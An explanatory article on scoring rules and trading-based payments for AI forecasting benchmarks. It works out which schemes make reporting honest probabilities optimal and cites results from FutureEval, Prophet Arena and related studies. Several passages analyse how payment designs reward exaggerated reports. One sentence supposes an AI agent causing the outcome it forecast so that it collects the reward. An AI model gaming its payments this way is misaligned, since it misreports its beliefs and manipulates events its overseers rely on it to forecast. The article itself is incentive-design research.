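# Paying AI forecasters by score, profit and rank: when honest probabilities remain the best report

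## What makes an honest probability the best report

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on the probability it stated and what then happened. Glenn Brier published the best-known one in a weather journal in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed its main alternative two years later. Forecasting tournaments and AI benchmarks now use both. They are attractive because a forecaster earns the highest average payment by stating the probability it actually holds.

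That guarantee covers only the score. AI forecasters now also earn trading profits, choose which bets to take and compete for prizes, and each of these adds a payment to the score or replaces it. A designer can rely on honest reports only if reporting the true belief is also the best choice under each added payment on its own. Two distortions might happen to cancel, but a designer should not count on that.

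### Proper scoring rules

A forecaster reports the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as a central bank raising its interest rate by March. Its belief, q, is the probability it assigns to the event, and its report, r, is the probability it states. The outcome, y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Whoever runs the scheme observes r and y, but never q.

A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the forecaster's belief q, reporting r = q gives an expected payment at least as high as any other report. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected payment. Expected payments are calculated using q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use these definitions in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

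A rule that is proper but not strictly proper can pay a dishonest report as much, on average, as an honest one. A useless rule that pays 42 whatever anyone reports is still proper, as Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, give the example of a commuter who can ride, which is worth 4 in any weather, or walk, which is worth 10 on a clear day and 2 in snow. Walking is the better choice when the probability of snow is below 3/4. If the forecaster is paid whatever the commuter gets by acting on the report, no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one. But a forecaster who believes 0.10 can report 0.70 and be paid the same, because the commuter walks either way. A designer who wants to know the forecaster's probability, and not just which side of a threshold it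 falls on, needs a strictly proper rule.

The Brier score is one. It is the squared error (r − y)², paid here as a reward, −(r − y)², so that higher is better. With probability q the event happens and the reward is −(1 − r)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the reward is −r². The expected reward is therefore

−q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = −(r − q)² − q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain r, so the forecaster's report does not affect it. The term before it is zero when r = q and negative otherwise, so the belief q is the single best report.

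The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Its expected value is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). The slope of this, q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), is positive when r is below q and negative when r is above it, so the log score is strictly proper too.

If the payment is instead the probability given to what happened, without the logarithm, its expected value is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)r. This is a straight line in r, so it is highest at one end. Anyone who believes the event is even slightly more likely than not would therefore expect to earn the most by reporting certainty. The table gives all three payments for a belief of 0.60.

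| Report (r) | Expected Brier reward | Expected log score | Expected payment of the probability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | −0.24 | −0.673 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.696 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | −0.40 | minus infinity | 0.60 |

The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus makes the same point with a die. The chance of a six is about 17%. Under the straight-line payment, a report of 5% earns 0.80 on average, more than the 0.72 for the honest report. Under the log score, the honest report does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the 5% report.

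The table also shows that the Brier score penalizes small misreports only lightly. A misreport of ten percentage points worsens the expected score by 0.01, and one of forty points worsens it by sixteen times as much. A very small side payment can therefore be enough to induce a noticeable lie. The log score is similarly flat near a belief of 0.60 but steep at the extremes. By Metaculus' figures, a forecaster that moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if it is right and loses 2.3 if it is wrong.

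Brier and log are two members of an infinite family, and one picture describes all of it. Fix a report and plot the expected payment against the belief. The result is a straight line, because the belief only sets the weights on two possible payments. Let G(q) be what an honest forecaster with belief q expects. If honesty is always best, G is the upper edge of all those lines, so it curves upward (it is convex), and each line touches it at its own report. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, leaving aside some awkward infinite cases, the proper rules are exactly those of the form

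payment if the event happens = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

payment if it does not = G(r) − rG′(r)

with G convex and G′ its slope. Strict convexity gives strict propriety. For the Brier reward, G(q) = −q(1 − q). An auditor can use this as a test: if no convex G reproduces a payment formula, some belief exists at which misreporting pays.

The curve also determines how much a rule rewards research. Suppose a forecaster's belief is 0.50, and looking something up would move it to 0.20 or 0.80 with equal probability. Looking it up raises the forecaster's expected Brier reward from −0.25 to −0.16. Wang and Yu show that information never lowers the expected payment under a proper rule, and that it raises the payment more when G curves more sharply around the starting belief.

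### Adding scores and bending them

A scheme that pays a weighted sum of proper scores, with positive weights, is also proper, because each score has its highest expected value at r = q. If one of the scores is strictly proper, any other report lowers that score's expected value and cannot raise the expected value of the others, so r = q is the only best report. Gneiting and Raftery note the result for plain sums, and Zobolas and colleagues give the weighted version. Adding an amount that depends on the outcome but not on the report does not change which report is best.

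Metaculus's Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of the other forecasters on the same question. A forecaster cannot change the others' log scores, so on a single question it maximises its expected Peer score by maximising its own expected log score, which it does by reporting its honest probability.

The weights have to be fixed in advance. Metaculus, for example, averages scores over the life of a question. The question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes on any day, but No only at the end. If the average ran only up to the day of resolution, the early days would count for more when the answer is Yes, and a forecaster would gain by reporting nearly 100% at first and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus therefore gives a score of zero for each day between an early resolution and the scheduled close.

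Skill scores are more respectable but have the same fault. They divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the result is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For a single question, with the Brier score and a reference of 0.20, the division multiplies the squared error by about 1.6 if the event happens and by 25 if it does not. A forecaster who also believes 0.20 gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 0.015. The distortion shrinks as the number of independent questions grows, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed for the Brier skill score in 1973, so it matters most in small evaluations.

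Bending a score is more dangerous than adding to it. A nonlinear function of a proper score is generally not proper, because the average of a square is not the square of the average. Shift the Brier reward up by 1, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and pay its square. For beliefs between 1/3 and 2/3, setting the slope of the expected payment to zero gives

r = 3q − 1.

If the forecaster's belief is 0.60, its best report is now 0.80, and if its belief is 2/3 or higher, its best report is 1. The forecaster exaggerates, meaning that it reports a probability further from 0.5 than its belief. Here it triples the distance from 0.5, until the report reaches 1.

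Rank is a more drastic transformation of the score, because a tiny difference in score can decide the entire payment. Suppose a prize goes to the better Brier score on one question, and a forecaster believes the probability is 0.60 and knows that its only rival has reported 0.70. By the forecaster's own estimate, the honest report has a 40% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event doesn't happen, while any report above 0.70 has a 60% chance. Real prizes usually depend on many questions, which weakens the effect but doesn't necessarily remove it.

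### What the guarantee assumes

A strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal for a forecaster that maximises its expected payment and has nothing else at stake. A payment scheme is incentive compatible if each forecaster does best by reporting what it believes, and a scheme can use a strictly proper scoring rule without being incentive compatible.

One assumption is that the forecaster values the payment linearly, so that a second dollar is worth as much to it as the first. Gneiting and Raftery mention that Bayesian statisticians often call scores "utilities", a name that already includes this assumption. If the forecaster instead values money by its square root, a standard way to model dislike of risk, then its best report under the shifted Brier reward is about 0.58 when it believes 0.60. The distortion is small here, but larger payments and other preferences can increase it.

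The forecaster must also have no other stake in the event or in how people react to the forecast. A forecaster who holds a contract on the same event doesn't meet this condition, because they can use the score to insure against losses on the contract.

The forecaster must also be unable to influence the outcome. An honest forecaster of a 60% event expects a Brier reward of −0.24. A forecaster that can cause the event reports 1, makes it happen and receives the maximum reward of 0. Its report is in a sense honest, but the scheme has rewarded it for causing the event. This seems far-fetched for rainfall, but much less so for an AI agent asked whether a project it is working on will ship by Friday.

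### What counts as an incentive for a model

The theory assumes a forecaster who wants the payment. With AI systems, it is not obvious who or what that forecaster is, and the answer depends on the setting.

The one responding to the incentives is often a person, the bot's developer. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a series of tournaments for forecasting bots, offers developers a share of $175,000 a year in prizes. The developer picks the model, writes the prompt, and decides whether to average several runs or push the results toward 0 and 1. Ordinary incentive theory applies to the developer without any assumption about the model's preferences. Because the developer controls what is submitted, the model may produce its honest best estimate while the bot submits something else.

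Training works differently, because the developer adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs which earned more reward become more likely. This can happen even if the model has no information about the reward. Statisticians had a version of this long before language models. Gneiting and Raftery describe choosing a model's parameters to maximise its average strictly proper score, a procedure that converges on the true parameters as data accumulate. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) accordingly favours strictly proper scores even where no human is involved. Training on the straight-line payment from the table would instead push the model's answers toward 0 and 1, without any intention to deceive. How closely a trained model approaches the optimum of its reward is a separate, empirical question.

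A prompt may also tell a model about its stakes, for instance that it will receive a bonus for the top score. Propriety identifies the best reply for an agent that maximises expected payment, but a language model may ignore the sentence, imitate what a person would do, or calculate its best reply. The mathematics can't settle which it will do, so we can only find out through experiments on particular models.

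These questions matter in practice because AI forecasters are now roughly level with the best humans. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found ten professional forecasters ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935) and down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. ForecastBench compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with a record of exceptional accuracy. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from that group. This evidence is weaker than FutureEval's, which compares humans and bots in the same season, because the institute last polled its superforecasters in 2024 and extrapolates from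 there. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised systems and reports that experts still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions (if this happens, how likely is that?). *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects that nobody has established whether the leading ForecastBench systems forecast independently or largely repackage market prices. The firm has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, because a system that copies a good market price can score very well while adding nothing to it.

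## Adding trading profit to a score

A forecaster that copies the market price can't make money by trading on its forecast, because it never disagrees with the price. That makes trading profit an attractive addition to a score. Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast live prediction-market questions, publishes both a Brier score and the return from betting on each model's probabilities. Prophet Arena's *PM-RANK Documentation* describes software that uses market odds to calculate how much money each forecaster would have made and ranks them by that amount.

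Suppose an organiser combines the two. The forecaster only states a probability, r. The organiser turns it into a bet by a formula that everyone knows in advance, and pays

−(r − y)² + λ × profit.

The profit weight, λ, sets how much a unit of profit counts relative to the Brier reward. A contract costs m and pays 1 if the event happens. If q is the forecaster's belief after seeing the price, the forecaster expects to earn q − m on each contract it buys. This expected profit is called its edge. In the running example, the belief is 0.60 and the price is 0.50, so the edge is 0.10.

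Whether this payment keeps the report honest depends on the betting formula, and the commuter example from the previous section extends to a general test. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) proves that, for any decision with an uncertain result, a payment is proper if the organiser makes the decision that would be best for someone who believed the report and pays the forecaster the result. An honest report then gets the forecaster the best decision given its own belief, while any other report gets it a decision suited to a different belief. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) adds the converse, that every proper scoring rule arises from some decision problem in this way, and credits the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1971 work. For betting, this means that profit is proper if the formula always turns an honest report into the most profitable bet it can place, judged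 by that report.

### A fixed stake on the favoured side

In the simplest formula, every bet is the same size and the report only determines which side to bet on. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) defines Prophet Arena's average return this way, with a budget of $1 per question. The dollar buys Yes contracts if r / (Yes price) is at least (1 − r) / (No price), and No contracts otherwise. The return is the number of contracts if the bet wins and zero if it loses, averaged over all questions. It includes the stake, so a return of 1 means breaking even.

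At a price of 0.50, a dollar buys two contracts. A forecaster that puts the probability of Yes at 0.60 expects a dollar to return $1.20 if spent on Yes and $0.80 if spent on No. Its expected profit is higher if the organiser buys Yes, but a report of 0.51 leads to the same purchase as 0.60 or 0.99. Profit from this rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, meaning that no report beats the honest one but others can tie with it. Paying for profit alone can't elicit a probability.

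Trading profit can also rank a worse forecast above a better one. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the true probability is 0.60, the price is 0.50, and two models report 0.45 and 0.90. The report of 0.45 has the smaller expected squared error, 0.2625 against 0.33. But because 0.45 is below the price, that model sells and loses an average of 0.10 per contract, while the model that reports 0.90 buys and gains an average of 0.10.

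Adding the Brier reward, which is strictly proper, solves the elicitation problem: 0.60 becomes the single best report at any λ.

Adding trading profit to a Brier score can reward forecasters much more for finding small mispricings without distorting the probabilities they report. Suppose a forecaster starts at the market price of 0.50, and some research would move its belief to 0.40 or 0.60 with equal probability. The research raises its expected Brier reward by only 0.01, but it raises the expected profit on a $1 stake by 0.20. The extra reward disappears when the research can't change which side of the bet the forecaster takes. If the price is still 0.50 but the forecaster starts at 0.70, research that would move its belief to 0.60 or 0.80 with equal probability adds nothing to expected profit.

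The organiser has to pick the side using the price it will actually pay. Suppose it compares reports with a noon price of 0.50, but by the time it trades, Yes costs 0.58 and No costs 0.42. A forecaster who sees the new prices and believes 0.55 expects a return of 0.95 from Yes and 1.07 from No. Reporting just under 0.50 switches the bet to No and lowers the expected Brier reward by only 0.0025, so lying raises the forecaster's expected total reward whenever λ is above about 0.02. Prophet Arena's definition avoids this problem if the organiser trades at the same prices it compares with the reports.

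### A stake that grows with the disagreement

Betting a dollar whether the disagreement is one point or thirty seems wasteful, so an organiser might scale the bet to the disagreement. Suppose the organiser buys 2(r − m) contracts, where r is the forecaster's report, m is the quoted price, and a negative number means a bet on No. At a price of 0.50, the organiser buys 0.2 contracts for a report of 0.60 and 0.4 for a report of 0.70. The factor of 2 makes the bet match the Brier score, as explained below.

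The profit is 2(r − m)(y − m), and the forecaster expects it to be

2(r − m)(q − m).

This is a straight line in r. If the belief is above the price, the line slopes upward, so the most profitable report is 1, however small the edge. The rule fails the general test because a dishonest report can make it place a bigger bet than an honest report would, and the forecaster expects the bigger bet to earn more.

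The Brier reward pulls the other way. Leaving out terms that don't contain r, the expected payment is −(r − q)² + 2λ(r − m)(q − m). Setting its slope to zero gives

r = q + λ(q − m).

The forecaster exaggerates the gap between its belief and the market price by a factor of 1 + λ. With a belief of 0.60 and a price of 0.50, it reports 0.65 at λ = 0.5, 0.70 at λ = 1, and certainty at λ = 4. A forecaster that agrees with the market still reports honestly, but the distortion grows with disagreement, so it is largest where the forecaster's information matters most. Doubling the number of contracts has the same effect as doubling the profit weight λ.

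The temptation to misreport is fairly weak in money terms. At λ = 1, moving from an honest 0.60 to 0.70 lowers the forecaster's expected Brier reward by 0.01 and raises its expected profit by 0.02, a net gain of 0.01. A careless forecaster might never notice this gain, but it grows with the square of the edge, and a developer tuning a bot over thousands of questions could easily find it.

Switching to another score doesn't help if the bet changes with it. For any strictly proper score with the convex curve G from the previous section, suppose the organiser buys G′(r) − G′(m) contracts, which is 2(r − m) for the Brier reward. The slope of the expected score is G″(r)(q − r) and the slope of the expected profit is G″(r)(q − m). Adding λ times the profit slope to the score slope and setting the sum to zero gives r = q + λ(q − m) again. Keeping the stake at 2(r − m) while scoring with logarithms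 reduces the distortion in the running example. The best report is then about 0.65 at λ = 1, and at λ = 4 it is 0.75 instead of certainty.

An organiser who knows λ and m could try to undo the exaggeration by calculating q = (r + λm)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 and a price of 0.50, this turns a report of 0.70 back into 0.60. But it also turns an honest report of 0.60 into 0.55, and the organiser can't tell which reports are honest. The correction also fails once reports hit the limit, because at the same λ and price every belief from 0.75 upward produces a report of 1.

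### An automated market maker

So far the organiser has bought as many contracts as it liked at one price. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, instead raises the price as someone buys. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, builds one from a proper scoring rule. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one, and they then receive the score of their own report and pay the score of the report they replaced.

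With the Brier reward, a forecaster who moves the price from m to r therefore receives

(m − y)² − (r − y)².

The same payment can be read as the profit or loss on a trade. Moving the price from m to r takes 2(r − m) contracts, as many as in the proportional rule, but the price rises steadily during the purchase, so the average price is halfway between m and r. Moving it from 0.50 to 0.60 takes 0.2 contracts at an average price of 0.55, for a total cost of 0.11. The trade earns 0.09 if the event happens and loses 0.11 if it doesn't, which matches the difference between the squared errors of 0.50 and 0.60 in each case.

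The forecaster can't change the old price's score, so it maximizes expected profit by maximizing its own expected score, which it does at r = q. In the example, moving the price to 0.60 earns 0.01 on average, moving it to 0.70 earns nothing, and moving it to 1 loses 0.15. Profit is a strictly proper score here, so adding any positive multiple of it to the Brier reward leaves 0.60 as the best report.

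Hanson's preferred version uses logarithms. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the trader's payment as b times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, for the outcome that happened. The constant b sets how much money it takes to move the price. With b = 1, a trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.60 earns 0.182 if the event happens and loses 0.223 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 0.60, her expected profit is 0.020. Moving the price to 0.70 instead would give her a small expected loss.

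Each trader pays off the previous one, so the total the organiser pays depends only on the first and last reports. If one forecaster moves the Brier version from 0.50 to 0.60, another moves it to 0.80, and the event happens, they receive 0.09 and 0.12. The organiser pays 0.21, the same as it would have paid a single forecaster who moved straight to 0.80. The organiser's loss is a subsidy that makes honest trading worthwhile. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.50, the loss is at most 0.25 under the Brier version and about 0.69b under the logarithmic one.

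The guarantee covers a single trade. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents trade against a logarithmic market maker, states that it holds only if the trader is risk neutral and cares only about its payoff in the current round. A forecaster that can trade again, or that already holds contracts, may have reason to move the price to something other than its belief.

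### Why a moving price keeps the report honest

The proportional stake and the market maker buy the same number of contracts, yet one rewards exaggeration and the other doesn't. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, prove an identity that accounts for the difference. If the number of contracts is G′(r) − G′(m), then

profit = score gap + Bregman divergence − liquidity loss.

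The score gap is the report's score minus the score that the market price would have earned as a forecast. The Bregman divergence measures how far the report r is from the price m. It equals G(m) − G(r) − G′(r)(m − r), which is the height at m of the convex curve G above its tangent line at r. For the Brier reward it is (r − m)². The liquidity loss is the extra cost of buying at prices that rise during the purchase, compared with buying everything at the quoted price.

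In the running example, the report is 0.60, the price is 0.50 and the bet is 0.2 contracts. At a fixed price, profit equals the score gap plus the divergence of 0.01. If the event happens, the contracts earn 0.10 and the score gap is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it doesn't, they lose 0.10 and the score gap is 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11. With the market maker, the average price is 0.05 higher, so buying 0.2 contracts brings a liquidity loss of 0.01, which exactly cancels the divergence.

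The divergence is positive whenever the report differs from the price, whether or not the forecast is accurate, so it acts as a bonus for disagreeing with the market. At a fixed price, the forecaster keeps this bonus and can increase it by moving its report further from the price. The table gives the expected values for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.60.

| Report (r) | Score gap | Divergence | Profit at a fixed price | Profit with the market maker |
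|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 |

Gu and colleagues prove that the liquidity loss cancels the divergence in every automated market maker of this type when the bet matches the market maker's own scoring rule. But Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest prediction markets, use order books, which are lists of standing offers from other traders. A small order there fills at the quoted price and barely moves it. An organiser who turns reports into small bets on such an exchange, or simulates bets at archived prices, is therefore using the proportional rule in its fixed-price form, and the honesty result for market makers doesn't apply.

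Markets can also fall between the two cases. Suppose the price rises in proportion to the number of contracts bought, and let φ be the fraction of the divergence that the liquidity loss takes back. The best report under the Brier reward plus λ times profit is then

r = q + λ(1 − φ)(q − m)/(1 + λφ).

At φ = 0 this is the fixed-price result, and at φ = 1 the report is honest. With λ = 1 and half the divergence taken back, a forecaster who believes 0.60 reports about 0.63. In a very thin market, where the liquidity loss is twice the divergence, the report falls to about 0.57 because the forecaster moderates it to stop the organiser from buying too much at bad prices.

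A gap between buying and selling prices has a smaller effect. For such markets, Gu and colleagues base the bet on the difference between the forecast and the price the trader pays, and place no bet when the forecast lies between the two prices. If Yes costs 0.52 and the bet is 2(r − 0.52) contracts, the best report at λ = 1 is 0.68 instead of 0.70. Forecasters whose beliefs fall inside the gap have no reason to misreport.

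These best reports all follow from the payment formula, and none is a result from Gu and colleagues' paper. They study how to trade on an existing forecast, so their forecaster never chooses what to report. Their main theorem is that the bet G′(r) − G′(m), which they call "proper betting", has a positive expected profit whenever the forecast has a better expected score than the price and the divergence at least covers the liquidity loss. They also prove that it is essentially the only strategy with this guarantee, apart from changes such as scaling every bet up or down.

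With only two outcomes, this second theorem doesn't rule out much. A forecast that scores better than the price is always on the same side of the price as the true probability, so any bet on that side has a positive expected profit before costs. The choice of bet starts to matter with three outcomes. In one of their examples, the forecast is 64%, 32% and 4%, the prices are 80, 10 and 10 cents, and the true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecast is poor, but its Brier score is slightly better than the market's. Dividing a dollar among the outcomes in proportion to the forecast loses 28 cents on average, while the Brier bet at its standard size gains 14 cents.

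A "proper" bet, in Gu and colleagues' sense, turns an accuracy advantage into profit, but it doesn't necessarily reward a forecaster for reporting its belief. The proportional stake is their proper bet for the Brier score, yet a forecaster paid its profit at a fixed price should exaggerate as much as it can. A forecaster can also profit without being more accurate than the market. If the true probability is 0.60 and the price is 0.50, a report of 0.90 has a score gap of −0.08 and a divergence of 0.16, so it makes money on average despite being a worse forecast than the market's.

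### Removing the bonus for disagreement

If the divergence, (r − m)², causes the exaggeration, an organiser can subtract it from the proportional bet's profit, which leaves the score gap. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this payment in a benchmark for AI agents. Its Alpha Score is the market price's squared error minus the agent's, averaged over the questions in a round, with the price taken at the deadline for committing forecasts. An agent that copies that price gets zero. The score is strictly proper, and unlike trading profit it doesn't grow when an agent takes larger positions. It is also exactly what the Brier version of Hanson's market maker pays for a single trade, but it doesn't require anyone to trade.

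*Properization* (2018) offers a more general repair. It proves that, under mild conditions, an organiser can make any scoring rule proper by paying each forecaster as if it had submitted the report with the highest expected payment given its stated probability. At λ = 1, a forecaster who believes 0.60 and says so would receive what a report of 0.70 earns under the old payment. Its expected payment is −0.21, the most it could get from any report, so it has no reason to report anything else.

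With the proportional stake, as long as the best report stays between 0 and 1, this repair produces a payment equal to (1 + λ)² times the Brier reward plus an amount that the forecaster can't influence. At λ = 1, the Brier reward is multiplied by four. When the best report reaches the limit, the repair is worse than a plain Brier reward. For example, at λ = 1 and a price of 0.50, beliefs of 0.80 and 0.95 both call for a report of 1 under the old payment, so the new payment is the same whether the forecaster reports 0.80 or 0.95.

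### Kelly betting

Professional gamblers often size their bets by the Kelly criterion, which gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. Under this rule, if the report r is above the price m, the organiser stakes a fraction (r − m)/(1 − m) of the forecaster's wealth on Yes. If r is below m, the organiser stakes a fraction (m − r)/m on No. For example, at a report of 0.60 and a price of 0.50, the organiser stakes 20% of the forecaster's wealth on Yes.

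Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that a bet based on report r at price m multiplies wealth by r/m if the event happens and by (1 − r)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. Here those factors are 1.20 and 0.80. Their logarithms equal the log score of the report minus the log score of the price. A forecaster that receives the logarithm of its wealth therefore receives a log score, and its best report is 0.60.

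Paying out the wealth itself rewards exaggerated reports. For the same bets, a forecaster who believes 0.60 expects a report of r to multiply its wealth by 0.8 + 0.4r. This is 1.04 for an honest report, 1.08 for a report of 0.70 and 1.20 for a report of 1, which stakes everything. Over ten such independent questions, honest reports turn a dollar into $1.48 on average. Reports of 1 turn it into $6.19 on average, but this average comes from a 0.6% chance of $1,024 and a 99.4% chance of nothing. As Beygelzimer and colleagues point out, betting everything maximises expected profit but makes bankruptcy almost certain over many gambles.

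In a combined payment, Kelly profit in money acts like a larger proportional stake. The rule buys (r − m)/(m(1 − m)) contracts per unit of wealth, so if the forecaster starts each question with wealth of 1, its best report under the Brier reward plus λ times profit is

r = q + λ(q − m)/(2m(1 − m)).

At a price of 0.50, a forecaster who believes 0.60 should report 0.70 if λ = 0.5 and 0.80 if λ = 1. The distortion is much worse for long shots, because a small stake buys many contracts at a low price. At a price of 0.05 and λ = 1, a forecaster who believes 0.07 should report 0.28.

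Many gamblers stake only part of the Kelly amount because staking all of it makes their wealth so volatile. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as staking the full Kelly amount on a belief partway between the gambler's own and the market's. If the market price is 0.50 and the organiser stakes half the Kelly amount, it treats a report of 0.60 as if it were 0.55. A forecaster that believes 0.60 and is rewarded with log wealth should then exaggerate and report 0.70, so that the organiser bets as if the probability were 0.60. To make smaller bets without creating this incentive, the organiser should stake the full Kelly amount from a smaller account.

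Yang and colleagues describe a family of betting rules with the all-in bet at one end and the Kelly bet at the other. Each rule splits a dollar between Yes and No to maximise the expected value of some function of money, ranging from money itself for the all-in bet to its logarithm for the Kelly bet. For a report of 0.60 at a price of 0.50, the all-in rule puts the whole dollar on Yes, the Kelly rule puts 60 cents there, and a rule halfway along puts 69 cents. A forecaster has no reason to misreport if it is paid according to the same function that the rule maximises. If an organiser bets by the Kelly or halfway rule but pays out plain money, the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate.

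This table shows the best reports for a belief of 0.60 and a price of 0.50, assuming the forecaster maximises its expected payment and has no other stake in the event.

| Bet rule | Best report for profit alone | Best report for the Brier reward plus λ times profit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stake on the favoured side | Anything above 0.50 | 0.60 at any λ | Honest, but only because of the Brier reward |
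| Stake of 2(r − m) at a fixed price | 1 | 0.65 at λ = 0.5; 0.70 at λ = 1 | Exaggerates |
| Automated market maker, single trade | 0.60 | 0.60 at any λ | Honest |
| Kelly stake, paid as log wealth | 0.60 | 0.60 at any λ | Honest |
| Kelly stake, paid as money | 1 | 0.70 at λ = 0.5; 0.80 at λ = 1 | Exaggerates |
| Half the Kelly stake, paid as log wealth | 0.70 | 0.62 at λ = 0.5; 0.63 at λ = 1 | Exaggerates |

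## What trading results reveal about accuracy

Among AI forecasters, greater accuracy often does not bring higher trading returns, though an organiser who adds trading profit to a score presumably hopes that it measures forecasting skill. Yang and colleagues compared 23 language models on 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before October 11, 2025. GPT-5 had an average squared error of 0.184, slightly better than the market price's 0.187, but it got back 94.3 cents for each dollar it bet. Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate than Grok 4 (0.194 against 0.189) but lost less money, getting back 90.9 cents per dollar against 86.4.

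Luck could explain some of this. The 95% interval around each squared error is 0.005 or 0.006 either way, which is more than GPT-5's lead over the market. Part of GPT-5's loss also seems to have come from costs that any bettor would have faced. A forecaster that copies the market price has no reason to pick either side, so it buys Yes every time under Prophet Arena's tie rule, and it got back 89.9 cents per dollar.

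### The same forecasts, scored and traded

Gu and colleagues ran a larger test with newer models. They collected 94,453 forecasts from 18 AI forecasters, each of which covered at least 600 resolved events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The 18 forecasters use only 14 underlying models, because some are the same model with a different prompt, marked by a letter after the name. For each forecast, the researchers simulated a bet at the buying and selling prices at the time and assumed the bet did not move the price.

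The table shows results for eight of the forecasters under the proportional stake of 2(r − m) contracts. All figures are percentages of the money spent, and the return equals the score gap plus the divergence, apart from rounding.

| Forecaster | Score gap | Divergence | Return | 95% interval for the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | 27.2 | +38.9 | +27.4 to +50.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | 16.7 | +29.0 | +16.7 to +42.7 |
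| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | 15.9 | +26.7 | +14.4 to +41.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | +16.8 | +2.3 to +33.3 |
| Kimi K3 | −15.0 | 19.9 | +4.8 | −8.2 to +18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | 64.8 | −0.2 | −7.8 to +7.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | −37.5 | 32.0 | −5.5 | −17.4 to +7.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | 45.6 | −6.8 | −13.2 to −0.1 |

Of the 18 forecasters, all five that scored better than the market made money, as did five of the 13 that scored worse. GPT-5.5 (B) is the only one of the latter five whose interval excludes zero. Its accuracy deficit is borderline because the 95% interval just excludes zero in the table's units but just includes it when Gu and colleagues average the gap per forecast.

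If the market price is right and a forecaster departs from it at random, then on average the accuracy it loses equals its divergence from the market, and its expected profit is zero. GPT-5.4's results fit this pattern, since its accuracy loss and divergence were almost equal. GPT-5.5 (B) lost only 15.4 points of accuracy with a divergence of 32.2, so its disagreements with the market contained some information, but they were too large.

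A short calculation shows by how much. Suppose GPT-5.5 (B) had moved only a fraction k of the way from the price to its actual forecast. Its score gap would then have been

16.8k − 32.2k².

This is −15.4 at k = 1, but it is positive for any k below about 0.52 and highest at about 0.26. Forecasts pulled three-quarters of the way back to the price would have been more accurate than the market. However, this k was chosen with hindsight, and one chosen in advance would probably do worse.

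The betting rule also has a large effect on returns. The next table shows the percentage return from each of seven rules applied to the same forecasts.

| Betting rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake proportional to r − m | +38.9 | +29.0 | +16.8 |
| Stake matched to the log score | +28.4 | +21.5 | +11.7 |
| Stake proportional to (r − m)/(1 − m) | +14.6 | +12.2 | +8.2 |
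| Equal stake on every market | +8.6 | +2.2 | +3.8 |
| One bet per question, on the largest disagreement | +8.8 | −19.3 | −3.5 |
| Smaller stakes on larger disagreements | −0.3 | −4.6 | −1.8 |
| Kelly, reinvesting all winnings | −100.0 | −100.0 | −100.0 |

Claude Fable 5 beats GPT-5.5 (B) by 12 points under the proportional stake and trails it slightly under equal stakes. The comparison is imperfect because the two did not forecast exactly the same events, but an organiser could still change a profit ranking by choosing a different staking rule.

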